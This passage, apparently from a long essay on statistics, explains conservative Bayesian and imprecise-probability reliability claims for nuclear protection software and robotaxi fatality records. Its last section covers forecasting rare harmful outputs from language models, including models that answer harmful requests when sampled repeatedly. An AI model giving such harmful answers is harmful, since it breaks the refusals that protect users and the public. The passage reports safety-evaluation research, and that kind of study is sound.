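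so the confidence in 10⁻⁴ must be at least 99.91%. An assessor with 99% confidence can claim only about 0.0101, a hundred times worse than the figure they believe in. Making y smaller hardly helps, because the claim can never be lower than the doubt x. Someone who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion demands still can't claim better than 1 in 100.

The worst case is far more pessimistic than what most assessors would have in mind. If an assessor's belief about the failure probability is lognormal with an error factor of 10, and 99% of it lies below 10⁻⁴, the mean is about 10⁻⁵, roughly a thousand times lower than the worst-case mean of 0.0101. Almost all of the difference comes from where the remaining 1% of the belief lies.

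Reporting only a confidence level discards information from test results in the same way. After the 4,602 successful tests described earlier, the mean failure probability was about 0.0002. A colleague who is told only that the failure probability is below 0.001 with 99% confidence has to allow for a mean as high as 0.011, about fifty times higher.

### Adding tests without a failure

A single successful test rules out a system that always fails, which changes the worst case. Updating on n successes multiplies the weight on each possible failure probability p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that failure probability passes n independent tests.

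The worst prior belief still has only two points. Let s be 1 − p, the chance that the system works on one demand. After n successes, the chance that it works on the next is the average of sⁿ⁺¹ divided by the average of sⁿ, both taken over the prior belief. We can gather all the belief below y into one point that leaves the average of sⁿ⁺¹ unchanged. This can't lower the average of sⁿ, because the (n+1)th root of the average of sⁿ⁺¹ is never less than the nth root of the average of sⁿ. The ratio therefore stays the same or falls, so failure becomes no less likely. The same argument applies to the belief above y.

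The lower point has to be at y. Moving it up towards y makes the better systems worse and also reduces their weight, since they become less likely to pass the tests. If the upper point is at z, the mean failure probability after n successes is

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

The worst z makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − z)ⁿ⁺¹x = (1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x)[(n + 1)z − ny − 1]

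which a computer solves easily. A system with a very high z would almost certainly have failed a test already, and one with a very low z does little harm. The worst value lies in between, at roughly y + 1/n when the doubt is small. For the assessor who starts with 99% confidence in 0.0005, the worst z after 50 successes is about 0.02.

Conservative Bayesian inference means choosing the least favourable prior that fits the stated beliefs and then updating it. The table gives some of Bishop and colleagues' results for y = 0.0005. Each result is the lowest failure probability per demand that the assessor can safely claim.

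| Tests without a failure | 90% confidence in 0.0005 | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.05048 | 0.01050 |
| 1 | 0.02682 | 0.01332 | 0.00301 |
| 10 | 0.00424 | 0.00231 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00128 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

At 99% confidence, the safe claim falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057 after 50 tests without a failure. Most of the fall comes from the first test. Before it, the 1% of doubt adds 0.01 to the claim. After it, the same doubt adds at most about 0.0025, because z(1 − z) cannot exceed a quarter for any failure probability z. After many tests, the doubt adds about x/(en), where x is the doubt, n is the number of tests and e is about 2.7.

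The safe claim never falls below y, however many tests the system passes. The worst case places all the belief in values below y exactly at y, so passing tests only shifts probability from z to y. Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too conservative for most real experts, who would take a million successes as evidence of a failure probability much lower than 0.0005. An assessor could support a claim below y by stating a second confidence level for a smaller failure probability, but people are very poor at judging such extreme parts of a distribution.

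### Belief that the software has no faults

The assessor can also get below y by giving some weight, α, to the possibility that the software has no faults. Fault-free software would never fail, because programs don't wear out. The table shows the safe claim for the same 99% confidence in 0.0005 when α is part of that 99%.

| Belief in no faults | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
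| None | 0.000537 | 0.000504 |
| 10% | 0.000484 | 0.000423 |
| 50% | 0.000278 | 0.000189 |
| 90% | 0.000080 | 0.000032 |

With any positive α, the safe claim approaches zero as successful tests accumulate, because a system with failure probability y will eventually fail a test, while a fault-free one won't. But the claim falls more slowly than Bishop and colleagues' formula implies. The formula places all the belief between 0 and y at y, however many tests have been run. That is the worst place for it in their tables, which stop at 1,000 tests. After several thousand, a lower failure probability raises the claim more, because a system with that probability is more likely to have passed every test. With 10% belief in no faults and 10,000 successful tests, the formula gives about 3×10⁻⁵. Placing the belief at 0.00021 instead of y still fits everything the assessor has said, and gives 1.1×10⁻⁴.

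Confidence that software has no faults matters most when estimating the chance that a system will run for its whole life without failing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, give the failure probabilities needed for 99% confidence of no failure: about 10⁻⁴ per demand for a life of 100 demands, 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ for 10,000. Being 99% confident that the software has no faults is enough for a life of any length.

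A much weaker belief is also useful. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider an assessor who states only a probability that the software has no faults. If that probability is 50% and a fleet of cars has used the software for a year without a failure, the worst-case chance of a second year without failure is 83%. This is the minimum of (1 + s²)/(1 + s), where s is the chance that faulty software would survive one year, and it occurs when s is about 0.41. With 90% belief in no faults, the worst case is 97%, and with 10% it is still 48%.

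A belief that a system is perfect can be easier to defend than a belief that its failure probability is tiny, odd as that may seem. Zhao and colleagues argue that the two beliefs need different evidence. A claim of perfection can rest on a design so simple that its makers had a good chance of getting it right. Someone who claims one failure in a billion demands seems to accept that the system has faults, and then has to know how rarely those faults cause failures.

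This argument is weak for Sizewell B's primary system, whose software had 100,000 lines. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that engineers must assume design faults even in programs of surprisingly modest size. The argument works better for a simple backup. Zhao and colleagues describe a plant with two protection channels, one complex and one simple, that is in danger only if both fail. They cite a result that the chance of both failing on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple channel has any fault. If these probabilities are 10⁻³ and 1%, the limit is 10⁻⁵. Assessors don't have to assume that the channels fail independently, because the result already treats a faulty simple channel as failing whenever the complex one does.

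However, the assessor won't know either of those numbers for certain. If they are 99% sure of each, they can be only 98% sure of the product. Putting that statement alone into x + y − xy gives a safe claim of 0.02, so the two-channel argument also needs very high confidence or test results to support a small number.

The evidence for fault-free software is never conclusive. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at earlier products of the same development process, or at how many faults a given set of checks usually catches. But nobody can be sure that an earlier product had no faults, only that it ran for a long time without showing any. They therefore let the assessor replace belief in a failure probability of exactly zero with belief in one very close to zero.

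### Surviving many future demands

The worst prior for the next demand may not be the worst prior for a whole lifetime. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the software has no faults, and it then passes 100 tests. For the next demand, the worst possibility is that faulty software fails about once in 80 demands. Such software would probably have failed during the tests, so passing them raises the assessor's confidence in no faults to 78%. Someone who used this prior to predict the next 10,000 demands would put the chance of surviving them at 78%.

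For 10,000 demands, the real worst case is a 52% probability of at least one failure. It occurs when faulty software fails about once in 1,900 demands. At that rate, the software would probably pass 100 tests but would almost certainly fail at some point in 10,000 demands. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using a prior that is pessimistic for one question to answer another.

Bishop and colleagues report what they call a conservative probability that the software has no faults. In their example, it rises from 10% to 15.5% after 1,000 tests. But the 89% belief that the failure probability lies between 0 and y could be concentrated so close to zero that 1,000 tests would hardly ever reveal a fault. The probability of no faults would then rise only to 10.04%.

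Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance of surviving m future demands. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and states a weight for each. If the system has passed k tests without a failure, the worst prior depends on a single value z. Each interval's weight goes to the point in that interval closest to z, and the chance of surviving is

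(1 − z)ᵐ × (m + k)/k

The assessor has to find z and this chance together, because updating the prior in the ordinary way must give the same chance. Setting m to 1 recovers the result for the next demand.

The solution also covers systems that have failed during testing. For the assessor who was 99% sure that the failure probability was below 0.0005 and stated nothing else, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of surviving any future demand to zero, no matter how many other demands succeeded. This is because all of the 99% could have been belief in a system that practically never fails, which the failure contradicts. That leaves only the other 1%, which could be belief in a system that nearly always fails.

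Salako and Muhammad call it "misguided" to object that this is too conservative, because the assessor hasn't stated any belief that rules it out. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor needs at least three intervals and grounds to think the software is very reliable but not perfect. They stress that conservatism is "relative, not absolute" and depends on the question, the observations, the statistical model and the stated beliefs.

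### Conditions on the tests

All these results depend on the same two conditions as the 4,602 tests described earlier, that the demands are realistic and that every failure is detected. At Sizewell B each simulated demand took about five minutes, so 4,600 tests would take 16 days of continuous running, and the 46,000 needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴ would take more than five months. Littlewood and colleagues thought 46,000 tests were feasible at considerable expense, but ruled out anything much more ambitious. They also pointed out that it is hard to make a simulator produce each type of demand as often as a real plant would. Operating experience can't replace the simulator, because the reactor needs its protection system too rarely.

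If the testers miss one failure in ten at random, 50 recorded successes provide about as much evidence as 45 would if they missed none. It is more serious if they always miss a particular kind of failure, because further tests then provide no evidence about it.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers records in which the kinds of failure that occurred are uncertain. To keep the assessment conservative, it calculates the confidence for every possible version of the record and uses the lowest. But in an example with two failures, one of the resulting lower limits stays at zero however many failure-free results the record contains.

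The formulas assume that the tests are independent trials and that the doubt x is about faults the tests could reveal, which excludes the hidden failure modes discussed later. The assessor also mustn't count the same evidence twice. If earlier tests helped to produce the 99% confidence, only new tests can count towards n.

### Is the method too pessimistic?

As Bishop and colleagues acknowledge, the method is too pessimistic to be useful before any tests. Salako and Muhammad's figures suggest that, even with test results, it can require a very large number of successes. An assessor who initially considers every failure probability equally credible needs 4,602 successes to be 99% sure that the system will survive the next 46 demands. If the assessor specifies only how much of that initial belief lies below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, the number rises to 46,861.

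The assessor in this example has left out a belief they held. Nearly all of their belief lies above 0.0001, and the worst case puts that part at about 0.00024. Yet if every value is equally credible, only 1 part in 5,000 of the belief lies between 0.0001 and 0.0003. Stating how much belief lies in a few more intervals would reduce the number of tests needed. The extra tests are justified only if the assessor can't defend such a statement.

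Consultants made a more practical complaint in a report for ONR, Britain's present nuclear regulator, after workshops in 2022. Most of the numbers in a plant's risk model are best estimates, but analysts often use deliberately cautious ones for software, so software failures may "artificially dominate" the results. If the software figure is ten times too high and the pump figures are about right, the owner may spend money on improving the software when spending it on the pumps would prevent more accidents. A worst-case figure is therefore suitable for checking whether a plant meets a limit, but a poor basis for ranking its risks.

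The method may also be too optimistic, because it treats the assessor's stated confidence as correct. In the original Sizewell B question, an assessor with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴ would need only four successful tests under the formula to make a safe claim of 10⁻³. With 90% confidence the assessor would need 44, and with 50% about 310. An assessor who initially considered every failure probability equally credible would need 998 to bring the mean down to 10⁻³.

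Four tests can rule out a system that fails half the time, but they give almost no evidence about whether the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the initial 99% confidence in that bound, and the experts at Sizewell B couldn't agree on how confident to be in it.

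## Driverless cars: a range of probabilities from a record with few fatal crashes

Unlike a reactor's protection system, a driverless car is in use all day, so its maker can collect hundreds of millions of miles of operating experience. That is still a short record for estimating a death rate, because deaths happen on American roads about once every 80 or 90 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compares driverless cars with the human rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

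### The rule of three

Suppose each mile has the same probability p of a death, independently of the others. The chance of n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so np must be at least ln 20, or 2.996. Statisticians round this to 3 to get the rule of three, which states that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 3/n. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09×10⁻⁸ gives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which explains the earlier figure of 4,602 tests for a probability of 0.001.

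Each death raises the requirement. After k deaths, the number of deaths expected at the human rate must be high enough that k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to the count's square root, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would require 8.8 billion miles.

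### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest public record in the United States. The figures it released in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five metropolitan areas, through the end of June. If nobody had died, Waymo would have been within a few days' driving of 275 million miles without a death.

But Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two in the first 127 million miles and adds that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned off the road to park, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car. The Berkeley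 researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that two in 127 million miles is a higher rate than the average American driver's, which is about one death per 80 million miles.

The division is correct, but two events are too few to support a firm conclusion. At the human rate of one death per 80 million miles, the expected number in 127 million miles is 1.6, and the chance of two or more is 47%. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate ran from about one-seventh to four and a half times the human rate.

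Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, the mileage is too low for a significant result, but its figures put a rough limit on the number. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. That category includes deaths, so the 271.3 million miles contained two or three fatal crashes, unless some were still waiting for a police report. At the average American rate, one would expect 3.4 deaths. The record is therefore consistent with a car somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous than human drivers.

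The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. If the true rate matched the human benchmark, 58 such crashes would be expected, and the chance of three or fewer would be around 10⁻²¹. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by an American institute funded by insurers, supports the results for injuries of all kinds. It covers 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, compared with 82% in Waymo's own longer record. The institute's researchers had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, and they could study only Waymo because no other company published its mileage.

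The 95% reduction doesn't fit the fatal crashes well. If Waymo had cut them by that much, the expected number would be under 0.2, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 75. The comparison is rough in both directions. Waymo points out that crash rates depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles in them. A crash between two cars that kills one person adds one to the national count of deaths but involves two vehicles, so comparing Waymo's involvements with national deaths overstates its relative risk. But the comparison also favors Waymo, because its cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, as the engineer Henry Liu told Zipper, and in California they were empty for about half their miles, as Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University noted. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison of fatality rates would take around 2 billion miles.

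Liu and Koopman also object to combining miles driven by different versions of the software, and Koopman would "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo was adding about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a version in use for three months would cover about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of what the rule of three requires.

### A set of priors

An assessor needs a prior to calculate the chance of a death on the next mile, which confidence limits don't give. With two or three deaths on record, the result depends noticeably on the choice of prior. Imprecise probability lets the assessor use a set of priors instead of picking one. The assessor updates each prior on the same evidence and reports the lowest and highest results, called the lower and upper probability.

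The statistician Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is the standard work on the subject, proposed a simple set for trials that either succeed or fail. Each prior in it is a beta distribution, which gives a failure probability p a weight proportional to

p^(st − 1) × (1 − p)^(s(1 − t) − 1)

Here t is the prior's mean, and s measures how strongly it resists new evidence. After k failures in n trials, the mean failure probability is

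(k + st)/(n + s)

so the prior counts as much as s earlier trials, of which a share t had failed. In the imprecise beta model the assessor fixes s and lets t be anything between 0 and 1. After n trials without a failure, the mean then lies between 0 and s/(n + s).

Before any trials the range is 0 to 1, which fairly reflects knowing nothing. With s = 1, it narrows to between 0 and 1/2 after one success and between 0 and 1/11 after ten. With s = 2, the upper ends are 2/3 and 1/6. The upper end is the simple failure rate if s more trials had been run and all had failed. It is lower than the rule of three's 3/n because it limits the mean failure probability rather than something like a 95th percentile.

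The table applies the model to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Rates are in deaths per 100 million miles, with each fatal crash counted as one death. The rate for human drivers is 1.25.

| Fatal crashes | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.37 | 0 to 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.74 to 1.11 | 0.74 to 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.11 to 1.47 | 1.11 to 1.84 |

With two crashes and s = 1, the whole range is below the human rate, but with s = 2 or a third crash, its upper end is above the human rate. These ranges cover only disagreement about the prior. For any one prior, the true rate could still be far from the mean.

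### Why the set can't contain every prior

The set of all priors is the natural choice if the aim is to assume nothing, but its range of failure probabilities stays at 0 to 1 after any number of successes. This is because the set includes a prior that puts all its weight on a failure probability of 0.9, which evidence can't change, and a similar prior for every other value.

Excluding the people who are certain doesn't help. Someone could put nearly all their belief on a failure probability of 0.9 and a tiny amount, d, on much safer values. A system with a failure probability of 0.9 survives a thousand trials with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so if d is much smaller than that, a thousand successes leave this person's estimate close to 0.9. A longer record would change their estimate, but the set also contains people with a smaller d, whose estimates would still be close to 0.9. The set's range of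 estimates therefore never narrows, even though each member would eventually learn from a long enough record.

Some restriction is therefore necessary and needs a justification, and fixing s is one option. The usual argument for s = 1 or s = 2 is that the sets then include, respectively, Jeffreys' prior (s = 1, t = 1/2) or the uniform prior (s = 2, t = 1/2), both standard priors for a state of ignorance. This argument is closer to a convention than a reason. However, someone unsure which value between 1 and 2 is right can use 2, because its range contains the range for every smaller s, so doubt about s doesn't start a damaging regress. After a long record without failures, using 2 instead of 1 at most doubles the upper end of the range.

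Restricting the set to beta distributions is a bigger assumption. No beta distribution assigns a positive probability to the failure probability being exactly zero, as the Sizewell assessors could to allow for fault-free software. Nor does any beta distribution put all its probability on two values, as the worst-case distribution in the Sizewell case does.

### Deciding with a range

Suppose a city needs a billion miles of taxi rides and cares only about expected deaths. Human drivers would be involved in 12.5 deaths. Robotaxis would be involved in between 7.4 and 14.7, because the city takes their rate to be between 0.74 and 1.47 per 100 million miles (two fatal crashes and s = 2). For a fleet split evenly between them, the expected number would be the average of the human and robotaxi figures, plus, say, half a death because human and automated drivers misread each other.

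| Option | Expected deaths at a rate of 0.74 | Expected deaths at a rate of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis only | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| Human drivers only | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Half and half | 10.4 | 14.1 |

The most cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest worst case, which is human drivers at 12.5, compared with 14.1 for the mixed fleet and 14.7 for robotaxis. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule keeps every option that is best under at least one member of the set. It keeps robotaxis, which are best if their rate is below 1.25, and human drivers, which are best if it is above, but drops the mixed fleet, which is never the best of the three. Walley's own rule drops an option only if a single alternative beats it under every member. It keeps the mixed fleet as well as the other two, because robotaxis beat it at low rates but not at 1.47, and human drivers beat it at high rates but not at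 0.74.

Levi's and Walley's rules give the city no answer, which their supporters regard as honest. The worst-case rule gives one, but it doesn't account for how much better things might be. Under that rule, the city would still choose human drivers if the range started at zero. With s = 1, the range ends at 1.11, and the city would choose robotaxis under all three rules. The cautious city's decision therefore depends on which of two conventional values of s is used.

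### Should probabilities be sharp?

Walley argued that a single number can't show how much evidence is behind it. Somebody who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and somebody who has never seen it may both give the probability of heads as 0.5, but only the first has evidence for it. The width of a range shows this difference. Walley interpreted the lower end, called the lower probability, as the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability as the least they would accept for selling one. Most people leave a gap between the two prices when they know little, and Walley did not consider this irrational.

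Defenders of sharp probabilities can answer the first point with the example of the two valves, where the difference in evidence changed the spread of belief but not the mean. Walley's stronger argument is that ignorance doesn't single out any particular spread. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the possible colours of a marble drawn from an unknown bag will give red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are red and not red, but 1/3 if they are red, blue and green, even though the bag is the same.

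Adam Elga argues against ranges of probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), using two bets on a claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person choosing is offered one bet right after the other and knows in advance that both are coming. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so it is foolish to refuse both.

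A person with a single probability p for H never refuses both bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, which is negative only when p is above 0.6. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars on average, which is negative only when p is below 0.4. But for someone whose range is 0.1 to 0.8, the average value could be as low as −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. If that person judges the bets one at a time, the worst-case rule requires refusing both, and the other two rules allow it. Elga considered various repairs and found that each was either implausible or let a bet already refused affect the value of the next one, for no reason the person cares about.

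Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga's requirements on sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with ranges can still choose sensibly. For example, a person who follows the worst-case rule can do so by planning ahead. If they accept A, adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5, so they will accept B. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end with nothing. Seeing this in advance, they accept A. Levi's and Walley's rules permit several choices without selecting one, so they still allow the person to refuse each bet, and the objection has more force against them. Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), showed that at least one imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, while others don't.

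These replies make ranges defensible if linked decisions are judged together. They don't give the city a reason for choosing s.

### Starting with confidence in the design

Road miles aren't the only evidence about a car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, let an assessor begin with a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, for instance because it has a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. In their example, the goal ε is a death rate a hundred times lower than human drivers'. They then look for the least favourable prior that fits this belief, as at Sizewell. If nobody has died, it puts θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate p. Requiring a final confidence of c gives

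n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

miles. With θ = 90% and c = 95%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death. With θ = 10%, it needs 476 million. At 50% the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, though theirs uses no prior at all.

The 69 million miles only halve the assessor's doubt, raising confidence from 90% to 95%. The assessor was already 90% confident in a remarkable claim before the car reached a public road.

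Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with failures, which earlier versions for nuclear software couldn't handle. For a record of two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the worst case moves the 90% down to the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. In their example that rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which would make two deaths almost impossible. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver then falls to about 1 in 700 billion. Even if all the 90% stays at the goal, the confidence falls to 1.7%.

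This reflects the definition of failure more than it reflects Waymo. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. No car design could by itself make such crashes a hundred times rarer. An assessor who expects a hundredfold improvement can therefore reasonably mean only deaths the car causes. The assessor then has to compare those with deaths that human drivers cause, which are harder to count than deaths in general.

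### Confidence that grows with the fleet

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, estimate the chance of no mishap over a limited future period instead of trying to show a tiny mishap rate per mile. They count only mishaps caused by the design of the self-driving system. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and sees it run for some time without a mishap, can be at least 94% confident that it will run for a further period five times as long without one. The 94% figure comes from the worst-case calculation by Strigini and Povyakalo described earlier, applied to a longer future period.

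A clean year therefore supports about five more years of driving for a fleet of fixed size, but a shorter period for a growing fleet. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the past distance then takes √6 times as long, so a clean year supports only another 1.45 years. If the company opens a second factory of the same size after five years, the supported period immediately falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. For a fleet whose total mileage keeps doubling at regular intervals, the period is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 doublings, however long the record is. Waymo's total mileage took a little over eight months to double up to June 2026, so if that pace continued, the fleet would drive another five times its past mileage in less than two years.

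The result is most useful for what the paper calls small fleets with limited tasks, such as heavy trucks in an open mine. With 50% initial confidence that the system has no faults, a clean record supports 95% confidence in further clean operation for only a fifth of the record's length. Bishop and colleagues also cite the first Ariane 5 rocket as an example of badly misplaced initial confidence. Its control software was developed and checked at great expense, but was certain to destroy the rocket.

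### Miles that aren't independent

The analysis so far treats each mile as an independent trial, but one event can stop many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped and blocked junctions at the same time. In Wuhan in April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go shut down across the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A million ordinary miles in a city with working traffic lights provide very little evidence about how the fleet will behave when the lights go out.

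Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with a model that has two numbers. The failure probability on any demand is x, and the probability that one failure is followed by another is λ. If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in runs, with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). The chance of n successes in a row is

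(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

which for small x is roughly e^(−n(1 − λ)x). The n trials therefore count as only n(1 − λ) independent ones. If λ is 0.9, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles become 2.75 billion. If λ is 1, the system either fails every time or never, and a clean record of any length is worth the same as a single success.

Nobody knows λ, so the assessor states only a probability that successive results are positively linked, and Salako and Zhao prove which prior is then the worst. They use a nuclear protection system as their example and conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The 4,602 successful tests discussed at the start gave 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001, assuming that the tests were independent and that every failure probability was equally credible beforehand. If the assessor allows a 1% chance that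 the results are positively linked, that confidence falls to about 2% under the worst prior. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, it falls to 68%.

The fall is so steep partly because that assessor started with only a 0.1% belief that the system was good enough. In the worst case, the 1% doubt falls entirely on systems that are too unreliable yet pass every test, which makes them ten times as probable as the good ones. If the assessor had started with a 90% belief in systems good enough to be almost sure of passing, the same 1% doubt would leave the confidence at nearly 99%. More testing of the same kind can't remove the doubt, because in the worst case the bad systems pass every further test too. For robotaxis, driving through more power cuts would help.

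## Language models: predicting rare harmful outputs from small tests

A widely used language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can receive a billion queries in a day, whereas Waymo, at its pace in early 2026, would need about five years to drive a billion miles. Before release, developers usually test for a particular kind of harmful answer with a few hundred or a few thousand queries. If 3,000 queries produce no harmful answer, the rule of three lets developers conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 per query. There could still be up to a million harmful answers in a billion queries.

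Much larger tests can miss the problem too. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to obey a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent once the public uses a model.

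### More than a pass or a fail

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a tester can give a model the same query thousands of times. The model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one partly at random. The same query can therefore produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely token. When it sampled tokens randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

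In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model produces a particular harmful output in response to each test query. They call this the elicitation probability. The failure probability per query is the average elicitation probability over all the queries users send. A few dangerous queries often contribute most of that average, so they forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future queries, which they call the worst-query risk.

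### A line through ten points

The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 50% has a score of 0.37 and 90% has a score of 2.25. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so any forecast score converts back to a valid probability. (The layered reactor estimates had no such protection and produced a probability above 1.)

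The next step is to rank the scores. With m test queries, the fraction of all queries that score above the i-th highest is about i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of this fraction, S, against the score, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S = as + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper has a minus sign before b, which is a slip.)

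A straight line in these units means that every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the elicitation probability by the same fraction. If the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴ for the most dangerous query in 10,000.

| Queries | Forecast worst-query risk | If the score rises a third more slowly | If it rises a third faster |
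|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1 million | 1.7% | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 30% | 6.5% | 58% |

The last two columns show a realistic amount of noise. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of the slope.

### When the tail isn't straight

The line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If the maximum of ever larger samples settles into a fixed shape after rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which

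S = 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. Far out in the tail the inner exponential is tiny, and since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, ln S is close to −(s − μ)/β. This is a straight line in s.

Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with training, where a model's errors shrink in a regular way as developers use more computing power. They reason that trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation. They also argue that any distribution whose maximum tends towards a Gumbel will have a straight tail, but this is true only over short distances. The maximum of normally distributed values tends towards a Gumbel, yet the normal tail keeps bending downwards. One normal value in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above it. A line through those two points puts the one-in-a-million value at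 5.38, but the true value is 4.75.

In that example the forecast is too high, which is the safe direction for an error. For tails heavier than a straight line, it is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum separate this curvature from two other sources of error. Noise in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, and a rare kind of query missing from the test makes it too low, sometimes by a lot.

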